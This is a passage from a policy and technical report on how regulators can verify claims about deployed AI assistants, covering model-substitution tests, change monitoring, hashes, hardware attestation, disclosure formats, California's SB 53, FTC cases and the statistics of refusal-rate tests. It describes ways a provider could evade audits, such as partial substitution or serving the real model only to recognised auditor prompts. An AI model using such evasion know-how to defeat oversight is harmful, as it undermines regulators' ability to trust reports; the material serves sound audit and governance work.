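A dishonest provider can also hide a substitution by using the substitute for only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from copies rounded to 8 bits. When the rounded copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest provider. This is because the distance the test measures is proportional to the square of the substituted share, so at 20% it is only 4% of what it would be under full substitution. A newer test, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), is also meant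 to estimate the substituted share. A provider might instead recognise the auditor's prompts and use the real model only for those, so auditors have good reason to use fresh prompts and ordinary accounts.

For closed models such as GPT and Claude, outsiders have no reference copy. A certifier could solve this by saving a large set of answers during the evaluation and comparing later answers with them. A certifier who holds the weights in confidence can use the more thorough method in *DiFR* (2025), which runs the provider's inputs and outputs through a trusted copy of the model and checks each token against a full specification, including the numerical precision and sampling settings.

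Other tests look for change over time and are cheap enough to run constantly. A model's log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and some APIs return the highest of them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x", request one token back, and test whether the average log probabilities have changed. In controlled trials, this could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

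The researchers followed 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because anyone can download the weights. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. So nobody outside those companies knows how many of the changes were new weights and how many were new server software. The method also requires the provider to return log probabilities, and only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many APIs, did so.

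Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that dependence. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With sampling randomness at its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but on these prompts it varies, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 monitored endpoints changed. One host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its changelog. It had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. However, the monitored endpoints were mostly cheap ones, and a broader search found no usable prompt for 22% of endpoints.

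Both methods compare an API's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so neither can detect that the provider was already serving the wrong model when monitoring began.

### Content hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and finding two files with the same string is infeasible in practice. A certifier can therefore compute the hash of the weights during the evaluation, print it in the certificate, and later compute the hash of the weights on the server. If the two hashes match, the files are identical. Hashing takes little computation, and the hash reveals almost nothing about the weights.

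Abraham and Bucknall found one host that works this way. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the identifier and call the same version months later. They conclude that the evaluator can verify that the two versions are identical to the last bit. That seems right only if the evaluator trusts Replicate's system to run the version the identifier names, because customers never see the files. Replicate also makes an exception for what it calls official models, which customers can call by name alone, without the 64-character version identifier.

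A copy of the weights rounded to 8 bits has a completely different hash from the original, even if the two behave almost identically, so a certifier needs separate evidence that one came from the other. A hash of the weights also covers only the weights, so it would have been the same before and after xAI's prompt changes made Grok post racist replies. A provider could hash the system prompt, filter and routing rules as well, but somebody would still have to establish that the servers use them.

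### Hardware attestation

Attestation supplies that evidence with a signature from the chip. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The chip computes a hash of what loads there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.

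Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to build a complete chain of custody:

1. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and code into a trusted execution environment, and the provider loads the encrypted weights. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The environment runs the test. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.
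3. To serve users, another such environment loads the model and compares its hash with the log. If they differ, it stops.
4. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the user's prompt and the reply.

The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to 4 bits. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models. Most of the gap with the GPU comes from running a language model on ordinary processors. Cai and colleagues tested a protected GPU, also with an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that the protection reduced output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Neither result shows how the protection would affect the price or speed of a frontier model spread across many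 GPUs, a setup the technology did not support when Schnabl and colleagues wrote.

As of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services, the four large companies examined in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), did not offer attested inference through their model APIs, though Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology to cloud customers. Ansari concludes that product decisions are holding it back more than missing technology is, and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. Cohere, a smaller provider, already sells a version. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a hosting service that runs models inside protected virtual machines and uses an outside service, Intel Trust Authority, for attestation.

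Attestation still requires trust in someone. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that it moves trust from the operator to the hardware vendor. Cohere's *Security Model* states that customers need not trust Cohere or the cloud provider but must trust some closed-source firmware. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks, vulnerable inference code and a malicious software image from the model provider among the threats its technology does not stop. Attestation is weakest when the provider also makes the chips. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's cloud AI service, observes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users.

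A valid signature can also cover less than a reader assumes. Some deployments attest only the software that starts the machine, not the model, so the provider could swap the weights without affecting the signature. Attested code can also be bad, because a trusted execution environment "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given" (*AI Identity*, 2026).

Cryptographic proofs could in principle do the same job without a trusted chip maker. The provider would attach a proof to each answer that a particular model had produced it, without revealing the weights. In the system Chauvin and colleagues reviewed in 2025, a proof took several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a scheme for full-speed commercial systems that would also cover hidden prompts, number formats and the sampling rule. No company in Ansari's survey offers such proofs.

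### The same weights in a different system

The hypothetical provider with two models, a router and a filter illustrates the limits of these methods. If its filter's catch rate drops from 90% to 70%, the provider exceeds its 0.5% limit even though the weights haven't changed. The table is a rough judgement of which methods would reveal this and other changes.

| Change | Output test on everyday prompts | Attestation of the weights | Attestation of weights, prompt, filter and router |
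|---|---|---|---|
| Provider replaces model A for everyone | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| A rounded copy answers 20% of requests | Rarely | Yes, if every answer is attested | Yes, if every answer is attested |
| Provider rewrites the system prompt | Probably | No | Yes |
| Provider loosens the filter | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Attackers find a phrasing that the filter misses | No | No | No |

The "probably" for system prompts is an inference, because the controlled trials by Chauvin and colleagues covered changes to weights, not prompts. A new prompt changes the text that the model reads, so it should shift the outputs. A filter for dangerous biology has no effect on the answer to "x", so an output test can detect a looser filter only if it includes requests that the filter ought to block. An auditor who includes those requests is close to repeating the safety test.

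Attesting the whole system would catch the looser filter, provided that the filter and router also run in protected environments and each answer comes with proof that it passed through them. In the last row, every component is the one the certifier approved, but the claim is still false. Proof that the components are unchanged cannot reveal this, so the certifier would also have to keep testing the system's behaviour.

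### Leaving room for quick fixes

Providers need to patch their systems quickly. They sometimes modify a model in response to a new jailbreak. xAI could withdraw its "MechaHitler" update within a day because it did not need outside approval. If each change needed a new certificate first, users would be exposed to known faults while the certifier reviewed the fix.

But a chain of custody only requires the provider to record a change, not to get permission for it. For its cloud AI service, for example, Apple promised to publish the software of every production version in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed (quoted in Willison, 2024, *11th June 2024*). Users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running software in that log, so Apple can release a fix as soon as it has logged it. The design still slows Apple somewhat in an emergency, because Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules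 out loading extra software onto a running server, even during a severe outage.

An AI company could log a hash and the time of each change to its filters, and show the contents to the certifier in confidence. It would not have to publish the filters, since doing so could help attackers. If a patch then caused trouble, a regulator could find out exactly what had been running and when. This matters because fixes and routine updates can go wrong too, as the "MechaHitler" update did.

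The number of entries would probably be manageable. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The true figure must be higher, since they counted only large shifts and their prompt would not have triggered most filters, but software can write log entries automatically. Deciding which entries should lead to a new evaluation is harder. Abraham and Bucknall propose thresholds for this, but expect providers to resist because of compliance costs and lost flexibility.

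## What a disclosure must contain for a regulator to rely on it

A log of every change to an assistant can establish what was running on a given day, but it makes no promise about how the assistant behaves. For that, a regulator needs a statement from the provider that is definite enough to enforce. A governance-grade disclosure is specific, complete and checkable enough for a regulator to act on. In practice it has six properties:

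- It names the version and configuration.
- It makes a claim that a test could show to be false.
- It gives the method and the uncertainty, so that someone else can repeat the test and knows how much variation to expect.
- It includes unfavourable results.
- It has a date for the test and for the period the claim covers.
- Somebody faces a penalty if it is false.

A reader can check most of these by looking at the document, but they can't tell whether the provider left out bad results. An investigator would need the provider's records to find that out, so a penalty works best alongside a duty to keep those records.

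Marketing usually contains no claim that could be false. A regulator cannot test "Our safest assistant yet", for example. A model card or system card is the provider's own report on a model or product and its tests. It could have all six properties, though most lack some. An audit report is the auditor's verdict on a disclosure, and the provider should remain responsible for the disclosure after the audit.

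Providers can also discourage checking through their terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers either restrict benchmarking or prohibit some competitive uses in ways that may deter outside evaluators. They propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

### How the main formats compare

Much of the public evidence about frontier models comes from system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that follows them reports the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also says in advance what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what would falsify its conclusions.

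Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM checklist. The reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included sample questions and concrete conditions for falsifying the conclusions.

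Details of method can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. But a regulator who didn't know that scores on the easier format might have a ceiling could have concluded from OpenAI's report that o3 was no more capable than o1.

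FactSheets are an older format, which Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) adapted in *FactSheets* from the supplier's declarations of conformity used in other industries. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, now asks AI vendors to complete a version with 23 open-ended questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 completed FactSheets. In 21, the vendor gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without a number. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Others answered the question about performance by describing the time their product saves.

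The coalition posts completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw the registry as a way to attract customers. The coalition's review focuses more on whether the answers are complete than on whether they are accurate, so a vendor can pass without disclosing anything a buyer could test.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists six things that whoever carries out an evaluation should report: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for what was evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and pay. Readers usually learned what the evaluators had tested, but rarely how much they could see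 or who paid them. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report that admits it had no outside review and justifies this gets full marks for review.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary in *AI Act Documents*, signatories keep documentation of each model up to date and provide relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and to the EU's AI Office on request. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. A regulator can therefore demand material that the public does not see.

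Existing documentation does not fully meet the AI Act's requirements. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation criteria from the Act. The average score was 64%. The highest was 90%, for Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the Act in mind.

| Format | Written by | Strongest on | Main gaps for a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Provider | Test results | Exact snapshot, falsification conditions |
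| GovAI FactSheet | Vendor | Intended use | Performance results, training data |
| STREAM | Provider, using a checklist | Version, method, uncertainty, falsification | Covers only chemical and biological benchmarks; no penalty |
| Audit Card | Evaluator | Access, pay, conflicts of interest | No penalty; no set claim to test |
| EU code documentation | Provider | Regulator's right to request it | Mostly about the model, not the deployed system |

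STREAM comes closest to meeting the first three properties, and the EU documentation has the most legal force. A regulator could combine them by requiring STREAM's level of detail for any claim about a deployed system. STREAM would need new criteria for this, since it covers capability benchmarks, not refusal rates.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) divides them into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78; Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36; and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the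 index's history.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024, but the drop may exaggerate the decline in openness, because the 2025 edition had tougher indicators and included some secretive companies for the first time. Other evidence in the report suggests that companies have become less open. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, and even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training.

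Most companies publish evaluations of their flagship models, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests, so a reader can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorization. IBM's index score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose than a maker of consumer chatbots. The index rewards disclosure, so a high index score doesn't mean the information is true.

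### California's law on frontier AI

Since January 2026, California has attached legal duties to some of these statements. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It has stricter rules for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million (MultiState, 2025).

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, except for statements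 that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to the governor's office announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 therefore has strong penalties but weaker requirements for detail. A developer can comply with a summary that doesn't name the exact snapshot or give any uncertainty, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law is also narrow. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A false claim that an assistant gives harmful answers to at most 0.5% of harmful requests would probably fall outside the ban unless the claim concerned something like biological weapons.

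Companies also revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and compared the changes with each company's account of them. On a strict reading, the accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes. The figure falls to 30% on a lenient reading, which requires only that the account mention the class of commitment that changed. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

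SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but not to list every commitment it changed. Zhu argues that a list would be more useful. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up comparison alongside each revision of its main safety policy. For one revision, the comparison showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear.

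*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check what companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and that until it does, the state will rely on companies' claims more than it verifies them.

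A ban on false statements could also make companies say less, since a company that says nothing about a risk can't be accused of misstating it. SB 53 limits this by requiring companies to publish disclosures as well as to be truthful. The problem remains for interviews, blog posts and other voluntary statements.

### Evidence for advertising claims

US consumer law covers a much wider range of claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have evidence for a claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore act against a company that lacked an adequate basis for a claim at the time, without proving that the claim is false.

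Workado claimed that the AI-text detector it sold was over 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, the National Law Review reports. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC every year for four years, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. If Workado had been required to state which kinds of text it had tested, the mismatch with its claim would have been obvious from the start.

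In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The agency alleged that they had deceived customers with false claims about the service, and the firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, to stop making misleading statements. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders.

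All three cases are about fairly simple claims. It is less clear what evidence a company would need to support a claim about its AI's refusal rate. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about training and testing. The FTC generally doesn't make advertisers publish their evidence, so the public may learn that it was missing only after an investigation.

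Deception law can also be used against safety controls. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). A provider that clearly disclosed its controls would presumably be in a stronger position, because deception depends on what consumers were led to expect.

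### The 0.5% claim as a complete disclosure

"At most 0.5% of harmful requests get a harmful answer" states a threshold, but not the conditions the claim covers, the evidence for it, how long it lasts or what would void it. Hsu and colleagues include these details in their profiles of AI agents at banks, which are a useful template. The table applies this template to the hypothetical provider with models A and B, 80/20 routing and a 90% filter catch rate.

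| Part | Public statement | Available only to the assessor and regulator |
|---|---|---|
| System | Web app, free plan, default settings; snapshots of models A and B; hashes of the prompt, filter and routing rule | The prompt, filter and routing rule themselves |
| Claim | At most 0.5% of harmful requests get a harmful answer | None |
| Method | 10,000 new requests in English, one attempt each; a published definition of "harmful"; two people grade each answer | The requests and the full grading guide |
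| Result | 20 harmful answers, or 0.20% (95% confidence interval 0.13% to 0.31%) | The 20 answers |
| Unfavourable results | The rate was 0.6% for requests that reached model B (12 of 2,000), and 2% overall before filtering | What the failures had in common |
| Not covered | The API, other languages, repeated jailbreak attempts | Any results the provider has for these |
| Dates | Tested 2–6 November 2026; valid until 31 January 2027, or until the provider replaces a model or loosens the filter | The log of changes |
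| Responsibility | A named executive signs, and the provider keeps the evidence for five years | The evidence, on request |

The overall result is comfortably within the limit, even at the top of the confidence interval. But model B exceeds the limit on its own, which the original one-line claim would not have shown. The users who get model B may not be a random group. If the router sends long conversations to B, for example, people who talk to the assistant for hours would face a higher rate than the overall one.

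The claim is false if a repeat of the test on the same configuration finds a rate clearly above 0.5%. A rate above 0.5% in Spanish would not make it false, because the claim covers only English. A provider could abuse such limits by excluding everything its system does badly, so the row on what the claim does not cover should be as prominent as the result.

### What the public, assessors and regulators should see

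Providers object to disclosures like this mainly because of competition and security. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about sensitive information in public documents, which rivals can read. On security, even the public column above reveals that model B is the weaker target. The provider could reduce the danger by publishing B's rate without saying what makes the router choose B.

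Tiered disclosure answers both objections by giving the public, assessors and regulators different amounts of detail. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) recommends tailoring disclosures to their audiences, with several documents at different levels of detail if necessary. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a form that marked each item as intended for companies building on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement.

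SB 53 also lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not require them to publish the summaries.

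Tiered disclosure may make providers more candid. One local official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". This comes from a single interview, but it is consistent with the finding that vendors treat public FactSheets as advertising.

The provider makes the first decision about what to withhold, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was justified. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists changes across four versions, but Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the portal that hosts it, so readers can't check the list against them. Regulators may also lack the expertise to use what they receive, as some local agencies do with FactSheets, and a regulator that stores every provider's filters and test questions becomes an attractive target for hackers. Inspecting the most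 sensitive material at the provider's premises may be safer than keeping copies.

Neither objection justifies withholding the version, the claim, the result or the dates, which reveal little about how the system works. The case for secrecy is much stronger for filter thresholds, unpublished test questions and successful jailbreaks. For material in between, such as the system prompt, the assessor could read the withheld text and state publicly whether it would change a reasonable reader's view of the claim.

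## Tests that can support a regulator's decision

An assessor who has read a disclosure still has to test the claim in it, and most published tests of AI systems are poorly suited to this. They are research benchmarks, built to compare models and track progress. A benchmark can do that with public questions, rough scoring and no agreed pass mark, as long as its flaws affect all models about equally. A regulator has to decide whether a particular system meets a limit, and needs an evaluation instrument, which is a test with its questions, procedure, scoring rule and pass mark fixed so that different assessors get comparable results.

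| | Typical research benchmark | Instrument for the 0.5% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Population of requests | Whatever questions the researchers collected | Harmful requests in English to the free web app, with a stated mix of types |
| Procedure | Each company picks its own settings | One attempt per request, default settings, ordinary accounts |
| Scoring | A grader with an unknown error rate | A grader whose misses and false alarms the assessor has measured |
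| Pass mark | None | 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.5% |
| Questions | Public, so they can end up in training data | From a secret pool, with replacements after use |
| Object of the test | Usually the model, through an API | The live configuration, including prompt, filter and router |

Only a test's questions need to be secret. If the procedure and pass mark are secret too, outsiders can't tell what a pass means. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents about the US government's voluntary framework for testing AI, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

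### How many requests are enough

Suppose an assessor sends 1,000 harmful requests to the hypothetical provider's assistant and two get harmful answers. The 0.2% failure rate is well under the 0.5% limit, but it could be luck. If the true rate were exactly 0.5%, the assessor would expect five failures, but about 12% of such tests would produce two or fewer.

By convention, statisticians accept a 5% risk of being fooled in this way. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the true rate *p* at which a result this good or better would occur exactly 5% of the time. For *k* failures in *n* requests, it solves

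Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* requests out of *n*. Two failures in 1,000 give a bound of about 0.63%. This is above 0.5%, so the test does not establish the claim. Four failures in 2,000 are the same 0.2%, but the bound falls to about 0.46%, and the claim is established. With no failures the equation shrinks to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and about 600 requests are enough.

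| Requests | Most failures that still establish the claim | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 38 | Over 99.9% |

All five tests protect the public about equally well, because a system at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing any of them. But the smaller tests are unfair to good providers. A system with less than half the permitted rate would fail the 600-request test 70% of the time, so its provider has a reason to pay for a bigger test.

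The provider might also repeat a failed test. A system right at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The assessor should therefore register each test before it starts and report every result, including those from tests stopped early.

A test can fail to establish the claim without showing that it is false. In a test of 1,000 requests, it takes ten failures to show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 0.5%. Two to nine failures neither establish the claim nor disprove it, so the law has to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the provider has the burden of proof, as NTIA recommends, two failures are enough to refuse a certificate. To punish the provider for a false claim, a regulator would presumably need ten.

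### Wrong scores and wrong questions

These calculations assume the grader makes no mistakes. If the grader misses one harmful answer in five, four recorded failures represent about five real ones, and the upper bound for 2,000 requests rises from 0.46% to 0.57%. The grader has to catch at least 92% of harmful answers for the test to support the claim.

False alarms can do even more damage, because almost all the answers in the test are harmless. A grader that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers adds about six false failures to a sample of 2,000, more than the four real ones. Together they raise the bound to about 0.85%, so a system that deserved a certificate doesn't get one.

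The assessor can easily correct false alarms by having people recheck every flagged answer. Finding the harmful answers that the grader missed takes more work, since they are among nearly 2,000 unflagged answers. To estimate how many it misses, the assessor can add 100 known harmful answers to the set being graded. If the grader flags all of them, the assessor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 97% of similar answers, and the bound rises only to 0.47%. The final result relies on two estimates that could each be wrong, so its guaranteed confidence is 90%. An assessor who wants 95% overall has to use stricter bounds for both.

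A larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative test questions. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 0.1% of plain harmful requests and 2% of disguised ones, such as those framed as fiction. If 5% of the test questions are disguised, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If 25% of real users' harmful requests are disguised, the rate in use is 0.575%, which is over the limit. The assessor could report the two rates separately and reweight them to match real traffic, but only the provider has the logs that show the mix, and the mix changes as people learn which disguises work. It may be more honest to restrict the claim to a stated mix of requests.

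Test questions are also often variations of one another. If an assessor writes 100 harmful requests and rewords each one 20 times, the system will tend to respond to the rewordings in similar ways. With a correlation of just 0.1 between rewordings of the same request, the 2,000 requests are worth only about 690 independent ones (2,000 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.1), and even a single failure in a sample of that size leaves the claim unproven. In a February 2026 report, NIST, the US government's measurement agency, recommends a type of statistical model that can account for differences between questions. NIST tried this method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

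### China's question banks

As written, China's national standard for generative AI is close to a complete test instrument because it sets both sample sizes and pass marks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion and supports their registration with the authorities. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. That document's contents page, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already lists sections on banks of test questions.

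| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content, across 31 types of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers safe in each sample |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

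The last row tests whether a model answers questions it should answer, a useful check that the 0.5% claim lacks. An assistant that refused everything would be useless but still meet the 0.5% limit, while it would fail the Chinese test. The test questions cover topics on which a model might be overcautious, including China's political system, history, religion and gender. The standard also calls for updating all the banks at least once a month.

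The 31 risks range from discrimination and breaches of privacy to incitement to subvert state power. A regulator elsewhere could copy the structure and choose different risks.

However, the test has several weaknesses as evidence for a certificate. The pass mark applies to the observed score, with no allowance for chance. A model that gives unsafe answers to 11% of the questions in the bank, more than the standard permits, would still pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six. A 10% failure rate also overstates how often ordinary users would get unsafe answers, because the questions are designed to provoke such answers and ordinary users ask few like them.

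More seriously, the 90% mark applies to the model's raw output rather than to the answers users receive. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing, so a filter that blocks bad answers afterwards doesn't count. The standard has separate requirements for the service's safeguards, such as detecting illegal input and suspending users who keep entering it, but no single figure describes what users see.

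The standard also sensibly suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. But if the provider draws the official sample from the same bank, the score will partly measure how well the model has learned those questions. In the introduction to its translation, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

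### Singapore's toolkit and American guidance

Singapore's AI Verify consists of a testing toolkit and a governance questionnaire that companies deploying AI complete themselves. The toolkit measures specific properties, such as bias between groups and robustness to particular inputs, and an outsider can repeat the tests without seeing inside the model. In Seth and Sankarapu's comparison of 21 governance instruments from around the world, AI Verify had the best match between the claims it covers and the evidence it requires, because it keeps the claims narrow.

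Singapore's AI Safety Institute also hosts a July 2026 guide to automated evaluations from an international network of government institutes, NAAIMES (2026). The guide does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards, including refusal tests, or how to interpret results. An assessor could use it to run the test of the 0.5% claim properly, but it would not help them write the harmful requests or decide what result is good enough.

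American guidance is voluntary and spread across several documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on how to choose, run and report benchmarks. NIST calls the practices preliminary and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy is not enough and asks for more guidance on reliability. Reliability matters for safety too, because two assistants with the same average rate of harmful responses can differ in how consistently they treat the same request.

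In August, NIST published another draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This is useful to a hospital choosing a product but less useful to a regulator, who needs two assessors to get the same answer about the same system.

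Two other NIST programmes have features that the guidance lacks. The AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, keeps its test data hidden from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that this prevents models from seeing the questions in advance, and that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text. In an earlier pilot called ARIA, NIST (2025) tested an application to which it had API access, rather than a bare model. If NIST combined hidden questions, tests of whole applications and a pass mark, it would have most of an evaluation instrument.

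The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to review the readiness of 24 countries, and concluded that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

### Capability tests with the safeguards off

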